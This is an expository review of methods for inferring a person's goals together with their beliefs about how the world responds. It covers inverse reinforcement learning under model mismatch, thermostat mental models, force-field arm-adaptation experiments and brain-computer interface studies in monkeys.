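# Inferring a Person's Goals Together with Their Beliefs About How the World Responds

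## How a mistaken belief about the world distorts the goals we infer

Inferring goals from behaviour means working backwards from what someone does to what they want. Economists, psychologists, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers all do this, often with the same mathematics. Most of their methods assume that people know what their actions will do, but often people don't. A smaller family of methods drops this assumption. These methods estimate what a person expects their actions to do, separately from what the actions really do, and interpret the person's choices based on those expectations.

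Home heating is a simple example. For *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) interviewed Michigan residents about their thermostats. One of them, a well-educated man Kempton calls Bill, said that on a cold day he might turn the dial up high to get a lot of air out fast, then turn it down after a while. The furnace runs at one speed and the thermostat only switches it on and off, so the air reaches 68°F no sooner with the dial at 85 than at 68. Bill's move looks pointless unless we know that he thinks the thermostat works like a gas pedal, with more heat coming out the further he turns it.

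Kempton named this the valve theory, and Bill is not the only person who holds it. In a Welsh study of 38 houses that Kempton cites, 62% of residents thought a cold house would warm faster with the thermostat turned up full. From this and other small samples, Kempton guessed that 25% to 50% of Americans use at least part of the theory. A later British study, *Case studies of mental models in home heat control*, also found householders with distinct and inaccurate ideas of how their heating worked.

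Suppose a device records Bill's thermostat settings and treats each one as the temperature he likes. It will infer that he likes a very hot house. The original Nest thermostat, released in 2011, built its heating schedule from users' adjustments in roughly this way. In *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman (2013) interviewed 23 users, one of whom complained that he had turned the temperature down for a visiting pregnant daughter and the Nest had then made the change part of the daily routine. He had a temporary wish rather than a false belief like Bill's, but in both cases the device infers a preference from an action without accounting for the reason behind it.

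### Dynamics, rewards and internal models

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. A state s describes the situation at one moment, such as the room temperature and the position of the dial. An action a is something the person can do. The dynamics T(s'|s,a) give the probability that state s' follows when the person takes action a in state s. A reward function R assigns a number to states or actions, higher for what the person wants more. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

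A person's internal model, or believed dynamics, is the transition rule they act on, written T_bel. It has the same form as the true rule T. *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk--Nash Equilibria* (2026) defines a "subjective" decision process that keeps the states, actions, reward and discount factor but replaces the true transition rule with the agent's own. The difference between T_bel and T is called the model mismatch.

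A wrong model of the world can make people too optimistic. In the numerical examples of *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026), an agent with a wrong transition model expects a higher return than it gets under the true dynamics. But a wrong model can also lead to good choices. Kempton points out that someone who comes in from the cold still feels chilly when the air reaches the right temperature, because the walls and furniture are still colder. Overheating the air for a while therefore makes the person more comfortable, and the valve theory, unlike the engineers' theory, leads people to do that.

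### Where the belief enters the equations

People do not pick the best action every time. Most of the methods therefore assume a soft-optimal policy, in which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, use three linked equations, known as the soft Bellman equations together with their choice rule. With the believed dynamics labelled, they are:

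```
Choice:  π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)) / Σ_a' exp(Q(s,a'))

Value of an action:
         Q(s,a) = Σ_s' T_bel(s'|s,a) · [ R(s,a,s') + γ V(s') ]
                       ^^^^^ the belief enters here

Value of a state:
         V(s)   = log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a))
```

Q(s,a) is the value the person assigns to taking action a in state s. It equals the reward they expect at the next step plus the discounted value they expect from the next state. V(s) is a softened maximum of the Q values available in state s. The logarithm of the ratio of two actions' choice probabilities is Q(s,a) − Q(s,a'), so we can directly infer only differences in Q from observed choice frequencies.

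The belief appears explicitly only in the average over next states. But because V is computed from Q, a false belief about one doorway changes the value of every state from which the person might walk through it. The true dynamics T do not appear in these equations and only determine what happens after the person has acted. This makes T_bel hard to measure. Fitting a predictor to recorded states, actions and next states recovers T, so Reddy and colleagues have to infer what the user expected from the actions alone.

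Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the inference of a reward function from observed behaviour, normally assumes that the person's believed transition dynamics, T_bel, match the true dynamics, T. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) simulates people for whom this assumption is false by changing only the transition matrix in the Q equation. In one case, the illusion of control, the person badly underestimates how random the world is.

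Economists derived the same choice rule from different assumptions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys models in which the person always takes the best action, but the observer cannot see part of the payoff. If that hidden part has a suitable distribution, the choice probabilities follow the same exponential formula.

### A fork in the road

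The smallest example that shows the damage has one decision in it. A person stands at a fork. Place A is worth rA to them and place B is worth rB, and the trip ends on arrival. They believe that left leads to A with probability p and otherwise to B, and that right leads to B with probability p and otherwise to A. Then:

```
Q(left)  = p·rA + (1−p)·rB
Q(right) = (1−p)·rA + p·rB
log-odds of left = Q(left) − Q(right) = (2p−1)(rA−rB)
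```

Over many trips the person goes left 80% of the time, so the log-odds of going left are log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. If they believe p = 0.9, then 2p−1 is 0.8 and rA−rB is about 1.39/0.8 = +1.73, which means they want A.

But suppose someone has swapped the signposts, and left really leads to A with probability 0.1. An observer who knows the road, and assumes that the traveller knows it too, divides 1.39 by −0.8 and gets −1.73. The inferred preference has the right size but the wrong sign. The outcomes seem to support this inference, since the traveller ends at B on 74% of trips, although they expected to reach A on 74% of them. A helper who acted on the inferred reward would take them to B every time. Observing a million more trips would give a more precise estimate of how often the traveller goes left (80%), but the inferred preference would still have the wrong sign.

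The inferred difference has the wrong sign only when the believed and true probabilities lie on opposite sides of one half. If left truly led to A with probability 0.6, the observer would infer a difference of 6.9, which has the right sign but is four times the true difference.

That last figure has a second use. Take an observer who doesn't know what the person believes and tries different values of p:

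| Belief p | Reward difference rA−rB that gives 80% left |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1.39 |
| 0.9 | +1.73 |
| 0.6 | +6.93 |
| 0.5 | none |
| 0.4 | −6.93 |
| 0.1 | −1.73 |

Every row with a number in it fits the choices perfectly. Someone who is fairly sure of the road and mildly prefers A goes left exactly as often as someone who is very unsure of the road and strongly prefers A, or someone who is mistaken about the road and prefers B. The data do rule out any reward difference smaller than 1.39, including indifference between A and B. Determining p and rA−rB separately takes further evidence, such as choices in other situations or a goal that the observer already knows.

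Bill's thermostat settings are ambiguous in the same way. He wrongly thought a high setting would heat the house faster, but he also felt that turning it up was "sinful", and Kempton notes that he therefore sometimes set the dial as a person with the other theory would. Kempton also faced the reverse problem in automatic records from a New Jersey house where someone adjusted the thermostat at least hourly whenever anyone seemed to be awake. He attributed this to the valve theory, but conceded in a footnote that a family quarrel over the right temperature could produce a similar record. He had no interview with that household to settle which explanation was right.

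### Three versions of the problem

How hard the inference is depends on what the observer knows beforehand, and published methods differ a good deal on this.

In some settings, the observer knows the reward but not the belief. If the observer at the fork knew that rA−rB was 1.73, they could infer from the 80% that p = 0.9. If they knew only that the person prefers A, they could infer only that p is above one half. Rawat and Rust offer professional tennis as a real case. Researchers could reasonably assume that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and so use the directions of serves to estimate what servers believe about their chances. Even then, they had to restrict the form the beliefs could take.

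Standard IRL takes the opposite case, in which the belief is known and the reward is unknown. It usually assumes that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities, which economists call rational expectations. Rawat and Rust observe that methods that learn from recorded transitions make this assumption implicitly, even though they never write down T. But a known belief need not be true. An observer who had measured Bill's valve theory could use it as T_bel and infer his tastes correctly. Some ambiguity about the reward would remain, since adding the same amount to rA and rB changes no choice at the fork. In longer tasks, adding γ·E[h(s')] − h(s) to the reward, for any function h of the state, also leaves the policy unchanged when the expectation is taken under the person's own model.

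When both the reward function and the internal model are unknown, the observer has to attempt joint estimation, fitting them together to the same behaviour. They are identifiable if an unlimited amount of the available kind of data would single out one reward and one internal model. At the fork, even unlimited data would not do this. Rawat and Rust argue the general case by counting free parameters. In a task with 10 states and 4 actions, a policy has 30, while the believed dynamics alone have 360, not counting the reward. The observer therefore needs something beyond the choices, such as a restricted form for the model, rewards that are known in some cases, or an assumption that beliefs are close to the truth. Reddy and colleagues report that their method could in principle run with unknown rewards, but that in practice this usually made the correct internal model too difficult to learn,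 so they first fit the model on tasks whose goals they knew, a procedure they call inverse soft Q-learning.

### Other reasons for a bad choice

A person can act badly with a perfectly good internal model, and the remedy depends on the cause.

People may also be wrong about the current state. Someone who understands thermostats may still turn one up because a faulty display reads 58 in a room at 68. Rawat and Rust describe psychologists' work on "Bayesian theory of mind", which treats people as planners who cannot see the whole situation and may hold false beliefs about it. Errors about the state are linked to errors about dynamics, because a person who can't observe the state has to use their internal model to carry an estimate of it forward. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) bounds the resulting error by a one-step mismatch term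 multiplied by (1−α^t)/(1−α), where t is the number of steps and α measures how much of an old error survives each step. With α below 1 the bound levels off, so a wrong model does limited harm to the state estimate when observations keep correcting it. The distinction between the two errors also depends on how the state is defined. If the state includes a hidden variable for the type of heating control, Bill's mistake about dynamics becomes a mistake about the state.

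Random error does less harm than a mistaken belief. Under the soft-optimal rule, the action with the higher Q is always more likely, however noisy the person, so noise alone never yields an 80% preference for the worse road. Misjudging the amount of noise also does limited harm. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that an observer who assumes the wrong level of randomness recovers the true reward multiplied by a positive constant. At the fork, the factor 2p−1 acts as such a constant when p is above one half, so a hesitant belief and noisy choices look identical there. When p is below one half, the factor is negative, an effect that no amount of noise can produce.

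Planning with a simplified model despite knowing better is the hardest case to distinguish from a mistaken belief. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, had 161 people steer a dot through twelve mazes, each with seven obstacles in full view, and then asked how aware they had been of each obstacle. Their theory, that people plan with a reduced transition function containing only the obstacles worth the mental effort, predicted the answers well. Awareness is only indirect evidence of what went into a plan, but a second experiment that tested memory for the obstacles gave consistent results. Participants in these studies left some obstacles out of their plans even though they had no reason to believe the dot could pass through them.

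Choices made with a simplified transition function obey the same equations as choices made with a false one, so a single task may not reveal which one a person used. Several tasks might, because a simplification can change with the stakes. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated drivers on a road where ice makes the car slip sideways with probability 0.4 and a driver who hits a parked car loses 100 points. A driver with a strong tendency to ignore ice crosses both icy patches, just like one who thinks ice grips as well as asphalt. A driver with a moderate tendency crosses the first patch and steers around the second. Reddy and colleagues assume that a person uses one fixed internal model for every task. No such model of ice easily fits the second driver, because one fitted to the first patch would predict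 that the driver crosses the other patch too.

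## From 1994: measuring what the motor system predicts by disturbing arm movements

Researchers who study arm movements can create a wrong idea in the laboratory, whereas Kempton had to find people who already misunderstood how their thermostat worked. Adults have a good sense of how their arm responds to effort, so if a machine suddenly changes that response, their internal model is wrong in a way the experimenter knows exactly. Their goal of reaching a target stays the same throughout.

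### The force-field experiment

Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi (1994), in *Adaptive Representation of Dynamics during Learning of a Motor Task*, had eight people hold the handle of a light robot arm and move a cursor to targets 10 cm away. With the motors off, their hands travelled in nearly straight lines. The robot then pushed the hand with a force f that depended on the hand's velocity v:

```
f = D·v      D = [ −10.1  −11.2 ]
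                 [ −11.2   11.1 ]   newton-seconds per metre
```

The field pushed a hand moving along the first axis at 0.3 m/s with about 3.0 newtons against its motion and 3.4 newtons across it. It exerted no force on a hand at rest, so participants could not tell whether it was on until they moved.

When people first encountered the field, they veered off course, slowed down and came back to the target in a hook. Over the course of 1,000 movements, the hooks disappeared and all eight people returned steadily towards their old paths, although nobody had told them to move in a straight line. Many said at the end that they were "not feeling" the field any more.

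Straighter paths alone don't show that participants had learned what the field does, because they could have stiffened their arms by tensing opposing muscles. Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi calculated that roughly tripling the stiffness would give almost perfect paths. So they switched the field off without warning. A stiff arm should still move straight, but a person who expects the push and counters it in advance should swerve in the direction opposite the push. Participants did, roughly mirroring their first attempts in the field, and this swerve, called an aftereffect, grew with practice.

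With the motors off, the bend can only come from the person's own commands, which would suit a field that was still on. Researchers therefore treat this aftereffect as a measure of the dynamics the person expects. Levy, Pressman and colleagues (2010), in *Adaptation to Delayed Force Perturbations in Reaching Movements*, found further support using a force that lagged 50 milliseconds behind the hand's velocity. When they removed that field, the aftereffect was shifted in time too.

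This reading assumes that the person still aims at the same place. In *What is the nature of motor adaptation to dynamic perturbations?*, Moullet, Roby-Brami and Guigon (2022) doubt this. They found the mirror-image pattern either absent or much weaker than standard models predict, and suggest that people adapt by aiming at shifted targets. If so, part of what looks like a changed belief about forces is a change in where the person aims.

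### Catch trials and error clamps

Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi randomly removed the field on about 9% of movements during training. These movements, called catch trials, have two drawbacks as a measure of expectation. The size of the bend also depends on how stiff the arm is and how quickly the person corrects the movement, and the surprise gives the person a new error to learn from.

Error-clamp trials avoid most of this. The robot confines the hand to a narrow straight channel and records how hard the person presses sideways against its wall. In *Reduction in Learning Rates Associated with Anterograde Interference* (2010), the channel was a simulated spring so stiff that the hand strayed at most 1.2 mm. A person who expects no field barely presses, while one who expects the whole field presses with a force equal to the field's, which *Motor imagery enhances performance beyond the imagined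 action* (2025) scores as 100% compensation. Because a channel also suppresses natural corrections, *Interference between Flexible and Adaptive Reaching Control* (Doyen, Lefèvre and Crevecoeur, 2025) used catch trials instead.

### From one movement to the next

Comparing behaviour before and after a block of practice cannot reveal how feedback on one movement changes the next, as Cheng and Sabes (2007), in *Calibration of visually guided reaching is driven by error-corrective learning*, point out. State-space models describe that step:

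```
x(n+1) = a·x(n) + b·e(n)        e(n) = f(n) − x(n)
```

Here x(n) is the force the person expects on movement n, as a share of the full field, and f(n) is 1 when the field is on and 0 when it is off. The retention a is the fraction of the old estimate that survives to the next movement, and b is the learning rate. With a = 0.95 and b = 0.2, learning runs like this:

| Movement | Expected force x | Error e |
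|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| After long practice | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Learning stops at 0.80 because at that level the person forgets 0.04 between movements and relearns 0.04 from the remaining error. Izawa, Rane and colleagues (2008), in *Motor Adaptation as a Process of Reoptimization*, cite several clamp experiments in which real people also stopped short, with the measured force reaching at most 80% to 82% of the field. In the model, each kind of test also changes the estimate it measures. One catch trial lowers the estimate from 0.80 to 0.60, while one clamp trial lowers it only to 0.76 because it produces no error to learn from.

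A single estimate can't explain everything that happens after practice. In *Interacting Adaptive Processes with Different Timescales Underlie Short-Term Motor Learning*, Smith, Ghazizadeh and Shadmehr (2006) proposed two estimates that learn from the same error and add up to the expected force. The fast estimate has a retention factor of a = 0.59 and a learning rate of b = 0.21, while the slow one has a = 0.992 and b = 0.02. After long practice the total settles at 0.75, with 0.62 from the slow estimate. Four movements in a reversed field then bring the total to about zero, with the slow estimate at +0.50 and the fast one at −0.51. If the robot now clamps the hand, the fast estimate fades within a few movements and the total climbs back to 0.46, although the person has not experienced the original field again. The paper reports this rebound in people. Someone who watched only the movements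 just before the clamp would have concluded that the learning was gone.

Both models assume that the field doesn't respond to the learner. This assumption fails when a device adapts to its user while the user is adapting to it. Neither model includes planning or reward. The equations would be the same whether x were a belief about the force or a habitual sideways push.

### What carries over to new movements

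The simplest internal model would be a look-up table that stores the force met at each position and velocity. Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi ruled this out by training people with the arm on the right and testing them with it on the left, where the aftereffect also appeared.

They then tested what forces people expected in the new place. People might expect the same forces at the hand, just as paint resists stirring the same way wherever the can stands. Or they might expect the same twisting forces at the shoulder and elbow, which in a new arm posture produce different forces at the hand. The experimenters designed a hand-based field and a joint-based field to match these two possibilities. The fields were almost identical on the right (correlation 0.99) and almost unrelated on the left (0.12). One participant trained on the right in the hand-based field. On the left, this person's paths were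 close to normal in the joint-based field (a correlation of 0.91 with undisturbed movements), even though they had never experienced it there, and poor in the hand-based field they had practised (0.62). On average, the eight participants' paths were also closer to normal in the joint-based field.

So someone who trained in the hand-based field had a model that was good on the right but false on the left, even though the robot's rule had not changed. An observer could predict the mistake from the form of the internal model.

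Other experiments tested that form. Conditt, Gandolfo and Mussa-Ivaldi (1997), in *The Motor System Does Not Learn the Dynamics of the Arm by Rote Memorization of Past Experience*, trained people on straight reaches and then had them draw circles in the same field. They compensated for the field about as well as people who had practised circles. Thoroughman and Shadmehr (2000), in *Learning of Action Through Adaptive Combination of Motor Primitives*, tracked how an error in one direction changed the next movement in another. The results fitted an internal model built from overlapping elements, each responding most to one hand velocity and less to others. Velocity includes speed as well as direction, so what a person learns at one speed should partly carry over to similar speeds.

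### Where people think their hand is

A forward model predicts the result of a motor command before feedback arrives. *Computational nature of human adaptive control during learning of reaching movements* (Bhushan and Shadmehr, 1999) cites grip as evidence that people have a forward model. When people hold a small object, their grip force changes in step with the load.

Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan (1995), in *An Internal Model for Sensorimotor Integration*, studied the forward model through people's judgements of where their hand was. Participants moved a hand in the dark, stopped at a tone and indicated where they thought the hand was. They overestimated how far it had moved, by an amount that grew over roughly the first second of movement and then shrank. Wolpert and colleagues explained this with a Kalman filter, which combines a prediction with noisy observations, weighting each by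 its reliability. Early in the movement the estimate relies mostly on prediction, and later sensory feedback corrects it. To reproduce the overestimate, they had to assume that the forward model exaggerates how strongly a command moves the arm.

The authors chose that exaggeration to fit the bias, so the overestimate itself doesn't test the model. The rise and fall is a better test. The method is attractive because it uses a person's report of where the hand is, so the observer doesn't have to assume anything about what the person wants. An aftereffect is hard to interpret without such an assumption.

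### A changed belief or a changed cost

Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi took the return to straight paths as a sign that people plan a path first and then work out the forces needed to follow it. On that view, any lasting bend in a practised movement shows an error in the internal model. Izawa and colleagues, including Shadmehr, argued instead that people look for the best movement under the new dynamics, and that this movement may not be straight.

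In one study, 28 people practised 9 cm reaches over three days in a field that pushed the hand at right angles to its motion. When the field was constant, they learned a slightly curved path, moving against the push early in the reach and then letting it carry them back. An observer who assumed that they wanted a straight line would infer that they overestimated the field, but clamp trials in other studies suggested that people counter only about 80% of it.

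Izawa and colleagues computed the movement that best trades off effort against reaching the target accurately and on time. That movement follows a bowed path, which takes about 16% less total force than a straight one. People whose paths bowed more tended to hit the target in time more often.

Bowing out helps only if the push is sure to come. For half of the participants, the field had the same average strength but varied from trial to trial, with a standard deviation of 30%. The theory predicted that they would stop bowing out and would move faster early on, leaving more time near the target, and they did both. In the last 50 trials the field was constant for them too, but they still bowed out less and reached higher speeds than the other participants. Both groups now faced the same forces and the same task, so the difference must have come from what they had learned earlier. A variable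 field might also be harder to learn, so a second experiment used forces that averaged zero. In that experiment, speed peaked at 209 milliseconds when the field was highly variable and at 243 milliseconds when there was no field.

These results are strong evidence against a fixed desired path, but weaker evidence for the model's particular cost function and belief, because Izawa and colleagues did not fit the two together. They set the cost function themselves, took the 80% figure from earlier work and compared the general shape of the movements.

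Even a clamp reading reflects more than belief. In the simulations, a controller with a perfect model of the field still pushed back with less than the full force at peak speed, because using less force saved effort. Some of the missing 20% may therefore come from saving effort rather than from an inaccurate model. Izawa and colleagues also acknowledge that it is unclear how to define a motor command or its cost in a real arm, which has reflexes and springy muscles. Brain-computer interfaces avoid part of this difficulty because the experimenter sets the whole mapping from neural activity to movement, as Golub, Yu and Chase (2015) did with monkeys in *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*.

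Doyen and colleagues instead changed the cost function and the dynamics separately. They widened the target from 2.5 cm to 30 cm, which makes sideways errors harmless, and used a force field to change the dynamics. People normally let a sideways shove carry them along a wide target. They did this less when the target widened in mid-movement and they were also adapting to a force field. Extra shoves also reduced how much they adapted. Cost and dynamics are separate terms in the equations, but a person's response to one depended on what was happening with the other. An observer who saw someone fight a harmless shove might therefore wrongly conclude that the person cared about ending in the middle of the target.

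### Learning without a forward model

All of this assumes that people adapt by revising a prediction and planning with it. Hadjiosif, Krakauer and Haith (2021), in *Did We Get Sensorimotor Adaptation Wrong?*, accept that people use forward models to keep track of the body but dispute that people use them to plan movements. On their account, an error adjusts the policy directly, so if the hand lands too far left, the next command shifts to the right. Haith and Krakauer had changed their minds since an earlier book chapter, where they argued that this kind of learning probably works by changing a forward model.

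Ordinary adaptation experiments can hardly distinguish the two accounts, so Hadjiosif and colleagues ran three experiments with 47 people using mirror-reversed feedback. Suppose a target lies 10° to the right of the mirror's axis. If the hand moves 10° right, the cursor appears 10° left and misses the target by 20°. The usual correction is to move further right, but moving 14° right puts the cursor 14° left and increases the miss to 24°. A person who had learned the reversal and planned with it would move left.

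Participants' automatic adaptation did make the errors larger. That alone doesn't rule out learning through a forward model, because someone whose forward model treated the mirror as a simple sideways shift of the cursor would also move further right. Stronger evidence comes from how the adaptation developed over time and varied across targets, which Hadjiosif and colleagues found consistent with direct policy learning and inconsistent with learning through a forward model.

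The dispute is partly about what "internal model" means. Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi wrote in 1994 that theirs was a model of the ideal controller, not of the arm. The aftereffects they measured show that people learned to produce commands suited to the field, but not that people could also predict what the field would do.

An observer inferring goals can tell a revised forward model from a directly adjusted policy when the person's goal changes. A person with a revised forward model can use it to plan for a goal they have never pursued in the new dynamics, whereas a directly adjusted policy helps only to the extent that the new movement resembles earlier ones. On a single task the two may be indistinguishable, so an observer could fit believed dynamics to someone who had only learned a habit.

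Several replies defend some role for prediction. In *Evidence for an efferent-based prediction contributing to implicit motor adaptation* (Szarka, Kim and colleagues, 2025), people pushed on a fixed handle to move a cursor that always travelled at an angle to the target. These people adapted even though their hands never moved, and Szarka and colleagues infer that the error people learn from depends partly on a prediction made from the motor command. But such a prediction could also train a policy directly, so the result doesn't show that people use it to plan.

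The mirror may be an unusual case. Telgen, Parvin and Diedrichsen conclude in *Mirror Reversal and Visual Rotation Are Learned and Consolidated via Separate Mechanisms* that people learn to cope with a mirror and a rotated cursor in different ways. Hadjiosif and colleagues measured the automatic adaptation that a mirror still triggers, so this objection limits their result more than it refutes it.

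*Understanding implicit sensorimotor adaptation as a process of proprioceptive re-alignment* (2022) gives a third account, in which the change is in where people feel their hand to be. The mistake is then about the current state, and neither the dynamics nor the policy changes. The paper acknowledges that its supporting evidence is correlational. In 2025, *Visuomotor Memory Is Not Bound to Visual Motion* still described the choice between forward model and controller as an open debate.

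### Deliberate aiming and context

Some adaptation is deliberate. Much of the evidence comes from visuomotor rotation, in which the cursor moves at an angle to the hand and people can decide to aim to one side. Wilterson and Taylor (2021), in *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training*, separated this aiming from automatic learning over five days and found that the automatic learning levelled off at a limited size. Experimenters usually remove the deliberate part by telling people to stop aiming to one side and reach straight for the target, then count any remaining shift as automatic.

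The remainder depends on what people think caused their errors. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution*, rotated the cursor in half-degree steps up to 70° and showed it 1.5 seconds late, a delay that largely eliminates the automatic recalibration of movements. When asked to reach straight for the target, people still missed by 10° to 14°. Wang and colleagues then told one group about the coming rotation and another only that people's movements tend to drift. The aftereffect shrank by 6.4° in the first group and grew by 9.2° in the second, although both groups had seen the same rotation and made similar errors.

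Wang and colleagues call this leftover shift implicit aiming and explain it by credit assignment. When the experimenter says that the rotation is gone, people drop the correction they attribute to the rotation and keep the one they attribute to their own bodies. An aftereffect of this sort therefore doesn't measure any effect on the cursor that a person had come to expect but now thinks has been switched off.

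People may also hold several internal models at once. Heald, Lengyel and Wolpert (2021), in *Contextual Inference Underlies the Learning of Sensorimotor Repertoires*, proposed the COIN (contextual inference) model. As *Modeling human visuomotor adaptation with a disturbance observer framework* (2026) describes it, the learner keeps a separate estimate of the disturbance for each context, infers how probable each context is, and acts on the average of the estimates weighted by those probabilities. Suppose someone has one context with no force and another with a force of 0.8. If they think the second is 75% likely, they act as if they expected a force of 0.6. If they become more confident that they are in the first context, their behaviour changes even though neither estimate has. The single T_bel in the choice equations would then be an average whose weights change from one movement to the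 next.

Wang and colleagues tested this idea with one-minute breaks during practice, after which people lose some of their adaptation. In COIN, this loss comes from doubt about which context applies, so it should shrink as people gain experience with the rotation. In the delayed-feedback task, the loss fell from 6.8° after the first break to about 2° after later ones. Another group saw a cursor that moved at a fixed angle whatever they did, which isolates automatic recalibration. They lost about 4° after each break, as a model of the cerebellum with no contexts predicted. The comparison is incomplete because COIN cannot meaningfully simulate a cursor whose direction does not depend on the hand's.

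Context accounts also explain savings, the faster relearning of a disturbance that someone has met before. On these accounts, the person recognises the old context and retrieves its estimate. But savings can arise without contexts. Shahbazi, Codol and colleagues (2026), in *A context-free model of savings in motor learning*, trained 40 artificial neural networks to move a simulated arm, exposed them to a force field, retrained them without it until their paths were normal again, and then brought the field back. The networks relearned faster the second time, although no input signalled whether the field was on. Savings were less common in smaller networks and fell to nearly chance level below 32 units.

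When Shahbazi and colleagues first removed the field, the networks swerved in the opposite direction, as people do. The networks had learned by adjusting the connections that produce muscle commands, their only output. An aftereffect can therefore appear in a system that has no separate forward model.

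## 2013 to 2015: reading a monkey's belief about a brain-computer interface

A brain-computer interface (BCI) uses a rule called the decoder to turn recorded neural activity into movement of a cursor or machine. BCIs are mainly meant to help people with paralysis, but they also suit the study of internal models, because the experimenter sets the decoder and records every neural signal that drives the cursor. A BCI user can follow the cursor only by sight, whereas someone moving an arm also gets feedback from touch and the sense of the arm's position.

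*Learning an Internal Dynamics Model from Control Demonstration* (Golub, Chase and Yu, 2013) used these advantages to estimate what a monkey believed about its cursor. The fitted internal model differed from the true dynamics and explained the monkey's neural commands significantly better than the true dynamics did. In 2015, Golub and colleagues extended the method and applied it to two monkeys. The experimenters chose the target on every trial, so they took the goal as known and estimated only the belief.

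### The true rule and the believed rule

Each monkey had an array of 96 electrodes in primary motor cortex, a region that sends out movement commands. In an average session, the array picked up 26 units in monkey A and 39 in monkey C, where a unit is one neuron or a few that the researchers couldn't separate. The monkeys sat with their arms restrained and earned a sip of water by steering a cursor from the centre of a screen to one of 16 targets, 7 to 8.5 cm away. They succeeded nearly every time, taking less than a second on average.

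Every 33 milliseconds (Δ), the decoder updated the cursor's position p and velocity v:

```
p(t) = p(t−1) + Δ·v(t−1)
v(t) = B·u(t) + b
```

Here u(t) lists how often each unit fired, averaged over the last five steps. The matrix B specifies how strongly and in what direction a spike from each unit pushes the cursor, and b is a constant offset. The researchers set B and b at the start of a session by relating each unit's firing to the direction of the target over about 40 to 50 trials.

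Internal model estimation, the method Golub and colleagues developed, assumes that the monkey acts on a rule of the same form but with its own numbers, marked here with a tilde:

```
Start:    p̃, ṽ = the latest position and velocity the monkey has seen
Predict:  p̃(k) = p̃(k−1) + Δ·ṽ(k−1)
          ṽ(k) = Ã·ṽ(k−1) + B̃·u(k) + b̃ + noise
Aim:      target = p̃(now) + α·ṽ(now) + noise,   with α ≥ 0
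```

What the monkey sees takes about a tenth of a second to affect its motor cortex, so the monkey always works from an old picture of the cursor. The method starts from that picture and runs each command the monkey has sent since through the believed rule. This gives the position and velocity the monkey believes the cursor has now. The last line adds the assumption about the goal, which is that the believed velocity points straight from the believed position to the target. Because α can take a new value at every step, this assumption restricts the cursor's direction but not its speed.

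The researchers could record the neural activity, cursor movements and targets but not the monkey's predictions, so they used expectation maximisation. Each round first estimates which predictions are likely, given the current guess at Ã, B̃ and b̃, and then updates that guess to best fit those predictions. The fit ran for up to 5,000 rounds. In 2013 the researchers estimated the feedback delay in the same fit, but in 2015 they measured it separately and held it fixed.

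A cursor that moves only left and right shows how neural activity can reveal a belief. Suppose each spike from unit 1 pushes it right at 10 mm/s and each spike from unit 2 pushes it left at 10 mm/s. The target is on the right, and the monkey produces three patterns:

| Unit 1 spikes | Unit 2 spikes | Actual velocity (mm/s) | Velocity if unit 2 did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | +30 | +30 |
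| 3 | 2 | +10 | +30 |
| 3 | 4 | −10 | +30 |

The neural record shows that unit 1 fires the same way each time, so the monkey's commands make sense if it believes that unit 2 has no effect. Someone watching only the cursor would think the monkey was steering erratically. In the first row, this false belief doesn't push the cursor off course, so one fixed internal model can produce both straight and wandering paths.

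But a monkey that knew exactly what unit 2 does and couldn't suppress its activity would produce the same table. Much of the argument over the method is about whether the researchers could rule out this explanation.

### Errors that make sense to the monkey

Before fitting a model, Golub and colleagues checked that the monkeys predict where the cursor is. They measured the feedback delay as the time between a target appearing and the first sign of it in the neural activity. It was 100 milliseconds in monkey A and 133 in monkey C, close to the 130 that *Internal models engaged by brain-computer interface control* had reported for one monkey in 2012. The monkeys' commands pointed best at the target when drawn from close to the cursor's current position, rather than from its position 100 or 133 milliseconds earlier, which was the last one they had seen. The monkeys were therefore compensating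 for the delay.

The main comparison used the angle by which the cursor would miss the target if it kept its current heading. With a cursor and target of 7 mm radius placed 85 mm apart, any heading within 9.5° of the target's centre counts as a hit, and a heading 30° off is an error of 20.5°. The researchers calculated this angle from the cursor's real position and velocity, and again from their estimates of the monkey's predictions. Errors were about 65% smaller in the second calculation (70% for monkey A and 59% for monkey C).

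On most trials the cursor went fairly straight and the two calculations agreed. On a minority of trials it wandered, as if the monkey had lost interest. Even then the predicted movements kept pointing at the target, so the monkey may have been steering correctly according to its own belief about how the cursor responded. The remaining third or so of the error could come from noise and lapses of attention.

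The 65% is weaker evidence that monkeys simulate the cursor's path. Golub and colleagues tried several versions of the model, including some with no forward prediction, and these versions left similar errors. Most of the improvement came from B̃, the push the monkey believes each unit gives the cursor. A version without Ã, the part that carries velocity from one step to the next, still explained 54% and 46% of the errors in the two monkeys' unsmoothed commands. The evidence for prediction comes mainly from timing. When the researchers fitted a model that assumed the monkeys aimed from the last cursor position they had seen, its commands still pointed most accurately at the target from more recent positions.

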